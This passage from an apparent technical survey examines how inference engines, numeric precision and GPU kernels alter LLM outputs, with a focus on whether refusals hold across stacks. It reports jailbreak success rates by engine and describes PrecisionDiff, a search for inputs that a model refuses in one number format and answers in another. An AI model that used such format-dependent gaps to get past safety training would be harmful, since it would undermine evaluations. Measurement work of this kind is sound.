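| Engine | DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM | 51.8% | 2.0% |
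| transformers | 48.9% | 2.0% |
| llama.cpp | 48.2% | 2.0% |
| LMDeploy | 47.3% | 2.0% |
| SGLang | 47.1% | 2.0% |
| Ollama | 42.9% | 2.0% |

For DeepSeek 7B, the success rate was 8.9 percentage points higher on vLLM than on Ollama. Without Ollama, the spread is 4.7 points.

Ollama also has the two hidden defaults that damaged this model's maths scores most, a repetition penalty and an extra start token. The penalty is the more likely cause of Ollama's low jailbreak success rate, because LMDeploy added the same extra token for this model and its success rate was only 1.6 points below that of transformers, compared with 6.0 points for Ollama. Pape and colleagues did not repeat the jailbreak test with the defaults removed, so nobody has confirmed this explanation.

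A lower success rate also does not necessarily mean that the model refused more often on Ollama. A repetition penalty can also spoil a long answer, and a response too confused to be useful may not count as harmful. This model did much worse at maths on Ollama too, so an operator who chose Ollama for its apparent safety might be getting a less capable model instead.

The remaining 4.7-point gap between vLLM and SGLang could come from kernels, undiscovered defaults or chance. If Pape and colleagues used the benchmark's standard set of 100 harmful requests, the gap is about five requests. If about 22 labels changed at random, the net difference would typically be that size, since √22 is about 4.7. That many changes is plausible for a reasoning model whose text almost always differs between engines.

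The scoring may have added some noise too. On transformers, the model got exactly the same maths score with every seed, but its jailbreak success rate had a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Greedy decoding with one request at a time should have produced the same responses with every seed in both tests, so the variation probably comes from the scoring.

Pape and colleagues conclude that the choice of engine affects security. The 8.9-point gap supports this for someone who installs these engines and keeps the default settings, but it doesn't measure how kernels affect refusals. The choice of engine also doesn't always matter. Llama's success rate was 2.0% on every engine, probably because it refused nearly all of these prompts by a wide margin.

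*Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026) compared transformers and vLLM on prompt injection, an attack in which outside text contains instructions that the model should ignore. The study measured how much the attack's success depended on the encoding of chat-template markers in that text.

| Model | Effect on vLLM (points) | Effect on transformers (points) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
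| Qwen3 8B | 12.0 | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 18.3 | 15.0 | 3.3 |
| Seed-OSS 36B | 55.7 | 55.0 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.2 | 55.0 | 0.2 |

With 200 cases per model, the largest difference between the engines amounts to eight cases. Drawing a different set of cases changed the results by about as much. The main finding, that the encoding matters, was the same on both engines.

Seed-OSS, at 36 billion parameters, is the largest model in any of these safety comparisons. Larsen lists models of 70 billion parameters and above as an open question. Thinking Machines' Feynman test showed that a 235-billion-parameter model can produce different texts in different batches, but the test included no harmful requests. Larger models often run on several GPUs, which adds sums whose order can change. But they may have wider margins on clearly harmful requests, so it is hard to predict whether their refusals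 would change more or less often.

### Searching for disagreements between number formats

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report much higher figures in *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models*. Their tool, PrecisionDiff, searches for inputs that make a model refuse in one number format and comply in another. They ran it on 50 harmful requests with four models of about 7 billion parameters, using greedy decoding. They counted a request as split if the search found at least one such input for it.

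| Formats (refusal in the first, compliance in the second) | Split requests, average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 and FP16 | 84.0% | 68 to 96% |
| bfloat16 and INT16 | 83.4% | 64 to 94% |
| INT16 and INT8 | 99.5% | 98 to 100% |

When both copies of a model used the same format, their outputs were identical, so the format caused the differences. However, these tests changed the format, not the kernel.

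The search also worked in the other direction. With a smaller search budget, it found refusal in bfloat16 and compliance in FP16 for 62 to 92% of requests, and the reverse for 52 to 72%. Wang and colleagues take the difference as a sign that models are safer in bfloat16, the format in which developers usually train them. The evidence for this is thin, because the test used only 50 requests per model and the reverse direction gave the higher figure for one of the four models.

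These percentages don't measure how often the two formats would disagree in ordinary use, because a search's success rate depends on how good the search is as well as on how common the disagreements are. If the formats disagreed on one input in a million, a test with 1,000 ordinary prompts would almost certainly find no disagreement, while a sufficiently good search might find one for every harmful request, a success rate of 100%.

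Wang and colleagues compared PrecisionDiff with random search under the same limit on the number of steps. PrecisionDiff found a split for 72% of requests with one model and 68% with another, while random search found one for 2% and 0%. They describe such inputs as occupying a very narrow region of the input space, yet they also claim that more than two thirds of harmful requests can get past a model's safety training through a change of format alone. The results support only the weaker claim that, for more than two thirds of the requests, a specially constructed input exists that the model refuses in one format and answers in the other. Wang and colleagues did not report how often the plain requests split.

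The scoring may also inflate the figures. It relied on the opening phrases of each response, so a refusal with an unusual opening could be counted as compliance. Errors of this kind accounted for most of the changed labels in Kadadekar's hand-checked sample. In a further test with random sampling, 90 to 100% of requests were split, but two sampled responses in the same format can also differ, and the paper reports no control for that.

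Such inputs still matter for security because an attacker can choose what to send. An evaluator who tests a model only in bfloat16 cannot assume that a copy in FP16 or INT8 will refuse the same inputs.

### Are refusals especially fragile?

In theory, refusals should be more sensitive to rounding than other answers. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) reports that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a response. The paper compared Llama and Gemma models with versions that lacked this training, and found that their predictions differed much more at the first few tokens than later on. Even a model without safety training can appear safe if its response begins with a refusal phrase. If refusal depends on whether the response opens with "I cannot" or "Sure", a single token flip might turn a refusal into a harmful answer.

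This could happen often only if the logit margin at those tokens were small. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran a model with half a billion parameters on 32,640 positions in FP16, first one text at a time and then in batches of 32. The preferred token changed at 62 positions with a margin below 0.05 and at none of the 31,235 positions with a larger margin.

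In bfloat16, where rounding steps are eight times as large, 99.9% of changes in the margin were no more than 0.375. A lead of 0.375 means that the top token is about 1.5 times as likely as its rival, because e^0.375 ≈ 1.45. Now suppose that a model gives its refusal opening a probability of 99% and the best alternative 0.5%. The lead is

ln(0.99 / 0.005) ≈ 5.3

or about 14 times as large. Rounding of this size could not change the opening. The threshold depends on the stack, though. In Chen's comparison of INT8 kernels, some tokens flipped at margins of up to about 9.

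Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also found that the size of the rounding differences varied by only about 5% across positions in the text. The first tokens of a response therefore probably get no more noise than later ones, and a refusal is at risk only if the model already gave refusing and complying nearly equal probability. They tested a very small model on Wikipedia text, so the gap between those probabilities in actual refusals remains unmeasured.

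A decision that takes only a few tokens also leaves fewer opportunities for a token to flip. At a flip rate of 0.3% per token, roughly the rate produced by swapping attention kernels, the chance of at least one flip is 1.5% in the first five tokens and 59% in a 300-token maths solution. Many early flips would only replace one refusal phrase with another. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested defences against jailbreaks and found that 6.3% of responses changed when the same prompts ran again under greedy decoding. Among the responses that changed, the median pair was identical for the first 448 characters, by which point a model has usually either refused or begun to answer.

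The words that express a refusal can come a few tokens into a response. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) shows ten refusals in which "sorry" is the third token and "cannot", "can't" or "don't" begins at the seventh. It cautions that these positions show where the words appear, not where the model decides to refuse.

Safety labels changed no more often than other labels in Kadadekar's 15-model test, which counts against the idea that refusals are especially fragile. Masoudian and colleagues compared engines on factual questions and questions about social bias, and found larger differences on the factual ones. That result doesn't support the idea either, though their models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and a test for social bias is not a test of refusals.

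The explanation based on the first few tokens does not hold for reasoning models. *First Token Matters* (2026) found that these models tend to open their chains of thought with words such as "Okay" and "Alright" whether or not they go on to refuse. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) used a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to track the model's tendency to refuse. In reasoning models that did badly on safety tests, the probe's score dropped sharply at the last few tokens of the chain of thought, just before the answer.

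One of those models was DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, the model whose jailbreak success rate varied between engines. A reasoning model can generate thousands of tokens before it refuses or complies, and by then two stacks have often produced different chains of thought. Its refusals may therefore be less stable than an ordinary chat model's, but the cause would be the length of the text, not the importance of the first few tokens.

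Responses to borderline requests are more likely to be fragile than refusals in general. Larsen sorted the harmful requests into topics by keyword and called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses, across four temperatures, had the same label. Of the requests for copyrighted text, 89.3% were unstable, but none of the 15 about self-harm were. Most of that variation comes from random sampling rather than rounding, but either can change a response only where the model gives substantial probability to more than one continuation. Jailbreak prompts can push a model towards that state, so a test of only blunt harmful requests will probably underestimate how often refusals change between stacks.

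## Faults and differences found in deployed services

The experiments so far ran on servers that the researchers controlled. Companies that serve models to the public have also published accounts of faults, which show how such problems look to users. The most detailed is Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), which describes three faults that intermittently worsened the answers of Claude, the company's language model, in August and September 2025.

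### Three faults at Anthropic

Anthropic runs Claude on NVIDIA GPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs, which are chips built for neural networks.

| Fault | Models | Period (2025) | Effect | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | Sonnet 4 | 5 August to mid-September | Requests with short contexts went to servers set up for contexts of a million tokens | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
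| Token corruption | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, syntax errors in code | not published |
| Approximate top-k | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | late August to 12 September | The most probable token sometimes dropped out | not published |

The percentages for the routing fault don't show how uneven its effects were. Once a user's request went to the wrong server, their later requests usually went there too. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. On Amazon's cloud platform, the fault never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests.

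The other two faults were in software for TPUs, so they are not evidence about CUDA kernels, which run on NVIDIA GPUs. However, the top-k fault began with the same kind of rounding difference.

### How the most probable token disappeared

Claude normally picks each token at random from a shortlist of the most probable tokens, whose probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999. The server has to sort the probabilities to build this shortlist, which is slow because the model is spread over tens of chips or more. Anthropic therefore used approximate top-k, which finds the most probable tokens quickly but may get the least probable of them wrong.

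In December 2024, engineers noticed that the TPU version occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature 0. The model computed probabilities in bfloat16, but the part of the chip that processed them works in FP32. XLA, the compiler that turns the model's code into TPU instructions, converted some operations to FP32 by default for speed. Some steps of the token selection therefore used bfloat16 and others FP32, and they could rank different tokens as the most probable.

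An example with invented numbers shows how a token can be wrongly discarded this way. Suppose one step computes the highest probability as 0.4010 in FP32, and the next step discards every token with a probability below that value but reads the probabilities in bfloat16. Bfloat16 numbers of this size are about 0.002 apart, so the second step reads the top token's probability as 0.4004 and discards the token.

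Anthropic added a workaround, then in August 2025 rewrote the sampling code to remove the mismatch and took the workaround out, believing it was no longer necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a second bug. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, approximate top-k returned completely wrong results, and sometimes left out the most probable token. The same code gave correct results on a CPU. On the TPU, its behaviour changed with the operations that ran before and after it, and with whether debugging tools were on.

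The August bug was a plain fault, since rounding can't explain a completely wrong list. In the December bug, each operation was accurate to its own precision and the compiler behaved as its documentation allows, but the code wrongly relied on two differently rounded results agreeing exactly. This bug removed the best token outright, however large its logit margin, and is the clearest case in this section of a small rounding difference causing a large error.

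Anthropic rolled back the new code and then switched to exact top-k, which had become much more efficient. It also moved some additional operations to FP32 and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

### Why the evaluations missed them

Before a release, Anthropic usually runs benchmarks and safety evaluations and tries the new version on a small group of servers. These checks missed the faults, and Anthropic gives several reasons. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a wrong token doesn't always spoil the final answer. The evaluations were noisy, and the symptoms differed between platforms. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong.

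A rough calculation shows how hard a rare fault is to see in an average score. Suppose a model normally answers 80% of questions correctly, and a fault lowers this to 60% on 0.8% of requests. The average falls by

0.008 × 20 = 0.16 points

A test with 1,000 questions and 80% accuracy has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points. Reducing the standard error to half of the 0.16-point drop would take about 250,000 questions. In the hour when 16% of requests were affected, the drop would be 3.2 points. A 1,000-question test might detect that, but only if its requests went through the same load balancer as everyone else's during that hour.

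Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones, and said it would run evaluations continuously on its production systems. It also added a check for unexpected characters in the output.

OpenAI ran a similar investigation after users complained that Codex, its programming agent, had got worse. According to *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025), engineers ran evaluations on each type of hardware in the fleet, found slight performance problems on some older machines, and removed those machines. OpenAI does not say whether they rounded differently, used other kernels or had some unrelated defect. The engineers also traced answers that switched language mid-sentence to a bug in constrained sampling, which restricts the tokens the model may choose. The bug affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Claude's stray Thai characters looked much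 the same to users but came from a misconfigured TPU optimisation, so the symptom alone doesn't identify the cause.

### An attention kernel that lost small numbers

A fault in vLLM involved GPU kernels more directly. *The State of FP8 KV-Cache and Attention Quantization in vLLM*, by Kübler, Kurtić and colleagues, describes an option that stores the KV cache and computes attention in FP8. The option had been available for some time when they tested whether a model using it could retrieve a piece of information planted in a text of 128,000 tokens. On NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, the generation that includes the H100, accuracy fell from 91% with bfloat16 to 13% with FP8.

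The cause was the limited precision with which these chips add. The weighted sum of the value vectors has one term for each token in the context, here 128,000. NVIDIA's documentation describes the running total as FP32, but an H100 adding FP8 products keeps only 13 binary places, as Khattak and Mikaitis measured. The chip therefore loses products that are too small relative to the total. Once the total reaches 64, it discards products smaller than about 0.008.

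With the fix, the tensor core sums only one tile at a time, and the kernel adds each tile's result to a separate total in true FP32. Kuebler (2025), the same engineer with his name spelled without the umlaut in the code repository, reports in *Add two-level accumulation for SM90 FP8 FWD to mitigate long-context accuracy drops* that this raised accuracy from 13.0% to 89.2%. The model, the prompts and the FP8 format stayed the same, so the 76-point gain comes from the kernel. Quantisation can account for at most the remaining two points or so of lost accuracy. NVIDIA's newer B200 does not need the fix, which is consistent with the 25 binary places that Khattak and Mikaitis measured on it.

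Whether to call the old kernel faulty is partly a matter of definition, because it calculated the right formula and its only defect was rounding. But its errors made the model useless for the task, a far larger effect than the occasional token flip between two 16-bit kernels. The errors also grew with the length of the context, so a benchmark with short prompts, or a refusal test made up of one-sentence requests, might well have missed them.

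A reviewer noticed that a counter in the first version of the fix did not work as intended. That version had already scored the same 89.2%, so the test did not reveal the fault. Because the fix slows FP8 decoding by about 5% in most configurations, Kuebler added a build option that restores the old behaviour. Two servers with the same vLLM version and launch settings may therefore still add numbers differently.

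### Failures that had nothing to do with arithmetic

Garbled or missing output often leads people to suspect the kernels. In the forum thread *INT8 Tensor Core corruption on Turing sm_75 cuBLAS llama.cpp BPE tokenizer*, a user first blamed garbled text from llama.cpp on NVIDIA's INT8 tensor cores and matrix library. After 32 custom builds and more than 15 hours of work, the user traced the problem to a defective memory chip. The decisive test was running the same program and model on a second graphics card, which produced correct output. The method is sound, though this is one person's diagnosis.

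Prompt formatting caused a much larger failure with Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how an engineer ran Moonshot's test of tool calls, in which the model must request an outside program in a fixed format. The model made 1,286 valid calls in 4,000 requests through Moonshot's own service, but only 218 on vLLM.

The engineer then assembled the prompts outside vLLM and sent the finished text to the engine, and most of the failures disappeared. The kernels were the same both times, so they could not have been responsible. There turned out to be three causes:

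- **A missing marker.** vLLM left out the marker that opens the model's turn, so the model often carried on the conversation in plain text instead of calling a tool.
- **Stray code in the prompt.** vLLM converted empty messages into a list, and Moonshot's template printed that list into the prompt as program code.
- **A strict parser.** vLLM threw away otherwise valid calls if their identifiers departed slightly from the official format.

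After corrections to the template, the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000 (the post gives both 971 and 1,007). Many of the remaining errors were calls to tools not listed in the request. Moonshot's service blocks these calls with a component called the Enforcer, which restricts the model to the listed tools. The Enforcer does not come with the downloadable weights, and vLLM had no equivalent at the time.

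### The same model from different providers

Many companies host the same open-weight models, and customers usually can't see which engine, kernels or number format a host uses. In August 2025, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis compared eleven hosts of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on a set of competition maths problems, with 32 runs each. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reproduces the results. Eight hosts had a median score of 93.3%, and the other three had 90.0%, 83.3% and 80.0%. Two of the eight had scored lower earlier and improved without a new model, so their earlier shortfall probably came from their software or settings.

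Moonshot AI checks services that host its models. It says in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* that wrong decoding parameters, such as the temperature, caused a significant portion of the odd benchmark scores its users reported. It now enforces the correct parameters in its own service. Moonshot also found subtler differences between its service and other hosts, and calls them widespread. One of its six checks has the model write long solutions to maths problems, because short benchmarks can miss KV-cache bugs and damage from quantisation.

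The results of these checks can be hard to interpret, as an earlier round in Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* shows. In November 2025, the model Kimi K2 Thinking made 1,958 tool calls through Moonshot's standard service, 1,984 through its faster one and 1,703 through the host Fireworks. All of Fireworks's calls were valid, so the difference was in when the model called a tool. A different template, number format or kernel could cause this, and random sampling at temperature 1.0 also adds some variation. Independent checks would help, because Moonshot competes with the hosts it grades.

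In *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) sent the same questions to competing hosts of six open-weight models, and later added more models. (The first author is Liang He, not the Horace He of the Thinking Machines essay.) On a small maths test, the scores of Llama-3.3-70B ranged from 40% to 75% across eleven hosts. A small test exaggerates such gaps, but in a larger one, with 150 questions per benchmark, one host's copy of this model was severely degraded on multi-step reasoning. It was close to normal on knowledge questions, so an auditor who tried only those would have passed it.

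More expensive hosts were consistently faster but not reliably more accurate. Hosts that advertised the same quantisation (number format) could still differ sharply in accuracy. The differences could come from kernels, batching, settings or the details of the quantisation, and He and colleagues do not attribute them to any one of these. They also warn that limits on output tokens can distort the scores. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) reports that hosts also differ in more obvious ways, such as the length of text they accept and how they handle errors.

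### Different answers from one provider

Comparing averages across hosts gives little evidence of whether a single host is consistent. In *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026) tested this through OpenRouter, a service that passes each request to one of many hosts. Eight models labelled the ideology of sentences from British party manifestos, 100 times per sentence, across 33 hosts. Depending on the model, between 26% and 92% of sentences got the same label every time.

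A hundred identical labels is a strict standard. If each label has an independent 1% chance of differing from the usual one, the chance that all 100 agree is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

So a model could be 99% consistent on every sentence and still give a fully stable label to only about 37% of them.

For five of the eight models, most of the variation was between repeated runs on the same host, not between hosts. On the researchers' own hardware, the same task was perfectly reproducible at temperature 0. Changing batches would produce this pattern, as in the Thinking Machines experiment, but so could a host that runs several types of GPU or several software versions behind one address, or that handles the temperature setting differently. Higton and colleagues conclude that reproducibility depends on the whole hosting environment. A test from outside can't narrow down the cause any further.

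### Why no safety failure appears in these reports

None of these incidents links a safety failure to rounding differences between correct kernels. Anthropic and OpenAI describe worse answers, stray characters and broken code, but neither reports that a model complied with harmful requests it would normally refuse. The FP8 kernel's errors came from rounding, but the reported damage was to retrieval from long texts. The case closest to a safety failure is Kimi K2 calling tools it had not been offered, where the difference from Moonshot's service came from a missing component.

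This is weak evidence that such failures never happen. Companies found several of these faults because users complained, and a user who wanted a harmful answer and got one has little reason to complain. At the rate Kadadekar estimated for small models, a change of batch would alter fewer than two in every 1,000 responses to safety prompts. On a service that samples at random, these changes would be hard to distinguish from the usual variation between responses.

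Even if somebody reported a harmful answer, the company would have to replay the request on both kernels, with the original batch and cache, and find that only one led to a refusal before it could attribute the answer to the kernel. To do this, it would need to have logged which kernels ran and which other requests shared the batch. People can recognise a stray Thai word in an English sentence as a fault without such records, which is one reason most published incidents are of that kind.

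## Making kernels agree, and what it costs

A company could replay a disputed request far more easily if the other requests in the batch didn't affect its output. Several groups have built kernels or schedulers that ensure this. Others have produced bitwise identical results across different numbers or generations of GPUs. Most of these methods keep the arithmetic in a fixed order. LayerCast instead makes rounding errors so small that they rarely change a token.

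| Remedy | Different batch | Different number of GPUs | Different GPU generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels | same bits | may differ | may differ |
| LLM-42 (fast generation, then a fixed-order check) | same text | may differ | may differ |
| TBIK (matching reduction trees) with batch-invariant kernels | same bits | same bits | may differ |
| LayerCast (16-bit weights, FP32 arithmetic) | rarely differs | rarely differs | rarely differs |
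| ReproFuse (fixed-order FP32 kernels) | same bits in decode batches of up to 64 | not tested | same bits in the linear layers only |

None of these remedies makes two arbitrary kernels agree. The fixed-order methods run the same arithmetic everywhere, so an operator who later swaps a kernel loses the agreement. Chen's INT8 kernels are an exception, since they matched once their scales were powers of two. Run-to-run determinism seldom needs a remedy, because most kernels used to generate text already give the same output each time they run on the same input.

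### Fixing the order within a batch

Thinking Machines made each of the three kinds of reduction batch-invariant in a different way.

Normalisation is the easiest operation to make consistent across batch sizes. The kernel computes each token's whole sum on one core, even when the batch is so small that other cores are idle. Small batches finish quickly anyway, so the slowdown is usually tolerable.

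For matrix multiplication, the kernel uses one tile size and one tensor-core instruction for every batch, and never splits K. A decode batch has few rows, but a layer's output has thousands of columns, which usually provide enough tiles to keep the GPU reasonably busy. The essay puts the loss at about 20% compared with cuBLAS. *LLM-42* found a 63% loss on one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, where the same batch-invariant kernel peaked at 194 trillion operations per second and cuBLAS at 527. The paper attributes this to the lack of split-K and to features of newer GPUs that the kernel doesn't use.

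Attention needs two changes. The engine writes new keys and values into the cache before the kernel starts, so the blocks line up the same way whether or not part of the prompt was already cached. The kernel also divides the context into splits of a fixed size rather than into a fixed number of them.

The size matters because a kernel that always makes four equal splits can divide the same token's sum differently. If the engine processes the token at position 1,000 on its own, the splits end at positions 250, 500, 750 and 1,000. If it processes the token as part of a 2,000-token prompt, they end at 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000. The token can use only the first 1,000 positions, so its sum has four parts in the first case and two in the second. Splits of 256 tokens end at 256, 512 and 768 in both cases, so the sum is divided the same way.

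The scheduler also has to cut prompts at these boundaries. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives the example of two 6,000-token prompts on a server that processes at most 8,192 tokens at once. The server would normally take the whole first prompt and 2,192 tokens of the second. With splits of 2,048 tokens, the cut falls 144 tokens into the second prompt's second split, and its position depends on the length of another user's prompt. SGLang's deterministic mode cuts only at multiples of 2,048 tokens.

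In the 1,000 runs of the Feynman prompt, these changes reduced the number of different texts from 80 to one. SGLang's developers ran 50 trials per test with varying batches and found that ordinary kernels produced up to 18 different texts, while deterministic mode produced a single text in every test. In Kadadekar's test, batch-invariant kernels reduced the number of changed refusal labels from 22 to 0.

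### The cost on a busy server

Thinking Machines timed 1,000 requests to Qwen3-8B on one GPU, with about 100 tokens per answer. Ordinary vLLM took 26 seconds. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a better attention kernel reduced this to 42, still 62% longer than ordinary vLLM.

SGLang's developers timed the same model on batches of 256 requests. The table shows how much longer the deterministic mode took with each attention library.

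| Attention library | 1,024 tokens in and out | 4,096 tokens in and out | 8,192 tokens in and out |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashInfer | 43% | 46% | 24% |
| FlashAttention-3 | 27% | 30% | 36% |
| Triton | 55% | 45% | 45% |

LMSYS reports an average slowdown of 34.35%, excluding the Triton results. It compares this with the 62% slowdown in the Thinking Machines test, but the two tests used different engines and workloads. With FlashAttention-3, the deterministic mode never splits the context, which may be why the slowdown grew with the length of the text.

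*LLM-42* tested an early version of the same SGLang mode on Llama-3.1-8B and found that throughput fell by 24 to 36%. A loss of throughput is not the same as an increase in time. A server that loses 36% of its throughput needs

1 / (1 − 0.36) ≈ 1.56

times as long for the same work. The measured range therefore corresponds to a slowdown of 32 to 56%, somewhat worse than the developers' own figures for FlashAttention-3.

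Under live traffic, the delay can be much greater because requests queue up. The deterministic mode raised the median response time from 2.15 to 4.64 seconds at 12 requests per second, and from 2.84 to 10.6 seconds at 18 requests per second.

These figures are for the first versions of both modes, from around September 2025. SGLang's developers recommended their mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility, and hoped to bring the slowdown below 20%. An operator should measure the slowdown in the current release before deciding whether to use either mode.

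A safety evaluator can probably tolerate running a test set at two thirds of the usual speed, but a provider may not accept that slowdown on all its traffic. If the evaluator uses batch-invariant kernels and the provider uses ordinary ones, the test result is repeatable but comes from kernels that the public never uses.

### Checking the text after generating it

A batch-invariant mode slows down every request in the batch, even if only one needs it. *LLM-42* measured this with eleven requests on SGLang. In ordinary mode, the server produced 931 tokens per second. When one request needed a deterministic answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the rate fell to about 415.

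The paper's proposed system, also named LLM-42, generates text with the ordinary fast kernels and checks it afterwards. The idea comes from speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and a larger one checks them all at once, but LLM-42 uses the same model for both steps.

Suppose the server has confirmed a text that ends in "born", and the fast kernels continue it with "in New York". The checking pass reads the four tokens "born in New York" together and predicts the token that follows each one.

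| Last token read | Fast generation continued with | Checking pass predicts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| born | in | in | keep "in" |
| in | New | Queens | replace "New" with "Queens" |
| New | York | York | discard |
| York | nothing yet | City | discard |

The two passes disagree after "in", where the scores of "New" and "Queens" are almost equal. The server keeps "in", replaces "New" with "Queens" from the checking pass, and discards everything after it, which was generated to follow "New". Generation then resumes from "born in Queens". If all three tokens had matched, the server would have kept them and added "City". The user sees only tokens that have passed the check.

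"Queens" is chosen over "New" because the checking pass gives the same answer every time, not because "Queens" is more correct. The checking pass always handles the same number of tokens, padding with dummy tokens, so its kernels always add numbers in the same order. These kernels also treat every row of a batch alike, so a token's place in the window doesn't affect the result. The checking pass also overwrites the keys and values that the fast kernels stored, because rounding differences in them could otherwise affect later tokens.

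Longer windows make checking more efficient, but the server has to recompute more text after a mismatch. It recomputed 6.81% of tokens with windows of 32 tokens and 46.41% with windows of 256. LLM-42 therefore checks short windows from several requests together. With eight windows of 64 tokens and every request deterministic, the server recomputed 0.32% of tokens on a set of chat prompts and 10.97% on long scientific papers.

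In the test with eleven requests, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second, 2% below the ordinary mode. Even when every request had to be deterministic, it was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode on seven of eight workloads and 6% slower on the other. The paper reports speeds for only one model, with 8 billion parameters. The prototype also can't reuse cached prompts across requests, a technique many services rely on for speed. Bao and colleagues describe a simpler scheduler, CoRun, which processes each prompt separately and pads every decode batch to a fixed size.

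*LLM-42* suggests turning the check on for selected requests, such as evaluations and safety audits. This makes an audit repeatable with little overhead, but all other requests still go through the fast kernels unchecked, so when two tokens are nearly tied, a user may get "New" even though the auditor always got "Queens".

### Higher precision across GPUs

Yuan and colleagues developed LayerCast, which addresses changes in hardware as well as in batch. It stores the weights in bfloat16, converts each layer's weights to FP32 just before using them, and does all the arithmetic in FP32. According to Cooper and colleagues, LayerCast uses 34% less memory than a full FP32 model, and the text differs on fewer than 3.4% of problems. In their own tests on an A100, an L40S and an H100, the text differed on at most 0.51% of problems, compared with 31 to 100% in ordinary bfloat16.

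LayerCast saves storage but not memory traffic, because each multiplication reads a copy of the weights converted to FP32. For a model with 8 billion parameters, these copies total 32 GB, twice the size of the bfloat16 weights. An H100 that reads 2,000 GB per second needs at least 16 milliseconds per decode step to read them, compared with 8 milliseconds for the original weights.

To explain how often flips occur at each precision, Cooper and colleagues measured the logit margin at 2.6 million positions and found it below 0.1 at about 1% of them. Below that level, the share of positions shrinks in proportion to the margin. If ρ is the share per unit of margin and a change of GPU shifts the margin by Δ, the chance of a flip at any one token is roughly

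p ≈ ½ × ρ × Δ

The ½ is there because only half of the shifts go against the leading token. The median shift was 0.063 in bfloat16 and about 0.00003 with LayerCast. With ρ = 0.1, which is within the measured range, this gives

bfloat16: p ≈ ½ × 0.1 × 0.063 ≈ 0.003

LayerCast: p ≈ ½ × 0.1 × 0.00003 = 0.0000015

The bfloat16 figure is close to the 0.3% per token implied by Verma's swap of attention kernels. Over a 3,000-token answer, a flip is almost certain in bfloat16 and has about a 0.45% chance with LayerCast. Cooper and colleagues used the full distribution of shifts instead of the median, and their predictions were typically about 1.5 times the measured rates. In this model, making arithmetic ten times as precise reduces flips to a tenth, but no finite precision eliminates them.

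### Fixed arithmetic across GPU generations

ReproFuse, which Cooper and colleagues presented in September 2026, keeps LayerCast's combination of 16-bit weights and FP32 arithmetic but also fixes the order of addition in the linear layers. It follows four rules:

- **No tensor cores.** The kernels use the GPU's ordinary FP32 instructions, which follow a published standard and give the same bits on every generation.
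- **No autotuning.** The shape of the matrices alone determines the tile sizes and other settings.
- **An ordered split-K.** The number of parts depends only on the length of the sum, and the kernel always adds the parts in the same order.
- **No dependence on the batch.** During decode, these choices stay the same for any batch of up to 64 requests.

In tests on seven matrix shapes, the outputs were bit-for-bit identical on all three GPU types. With LayerCast's path through cuBLAS, no shape produced identical outputs on all three.

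The ordered split-K matters beyond this system because it fixes the order of additions while still splitting the sum. It ran 1.9 to 5.6 times as fast as an unsplit sum on five of six decode shapes, and slightly faster than the usual version with atomic additions. The Thinking Machines kernels don't use split-K, so some of their slowdown may be avoidable, although nobody has shown the same speedup for bfloat16 on tensor cores.

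FP32 instructions, which avoid tensor cores, took 2.4 times as long as TF32 on tensor cores at a typical decode shape and 5.6 times as long at a typical prefill shape. ReproFuse and LayerCast both avoid TF32, but ReproFuse was faster because it converts the weights inside the kernel, which halves the memory traffic. It was 1.17 to 1.43 times as fast as LayerCast on the A100 and H100, and 1.6 to 3.1 times as fast on the L40S. These figures don't compare ReproFuse with ordinary bfloat16 inference.

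The method doesn't yet make a whole model's outputs identical across GPUs, because attention, normalisation and sampling still use vLLM's kernels, and vLLM uses different ones on the H100. The A100 and L40S computed identical logits at 98.4% of positions, but each matched the H100 at only 9.6%. The remaining differences were tiny and changed the text of only one answer. All the tests ran on one NVIDIA GPU at a time, so they don't cover other makers' chips or models spread over several GPUs.

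### The same sum on one GPU or eight

Batch-invariant kernels alone don't give the same result on two GPUs as on four. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* explains why. In tensor parallelism, the usual way to divide a layer among the GPUs of one machine, some layers split the columns of the weight matrix. Each GPU then computes complete sums, so the result stays the same. Other layers split K, so each GPU computes only part of every sum and the GPUs have to add their parts together.

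Suppose K has four tiles with partial sums t₁ to t₄. Ordinary kernels add them as follows:

One GPU: ((t₁ + t₂) + t₃) + t₄

Two GPUs: (t₁ + t₂) + (t₃ + t₄)

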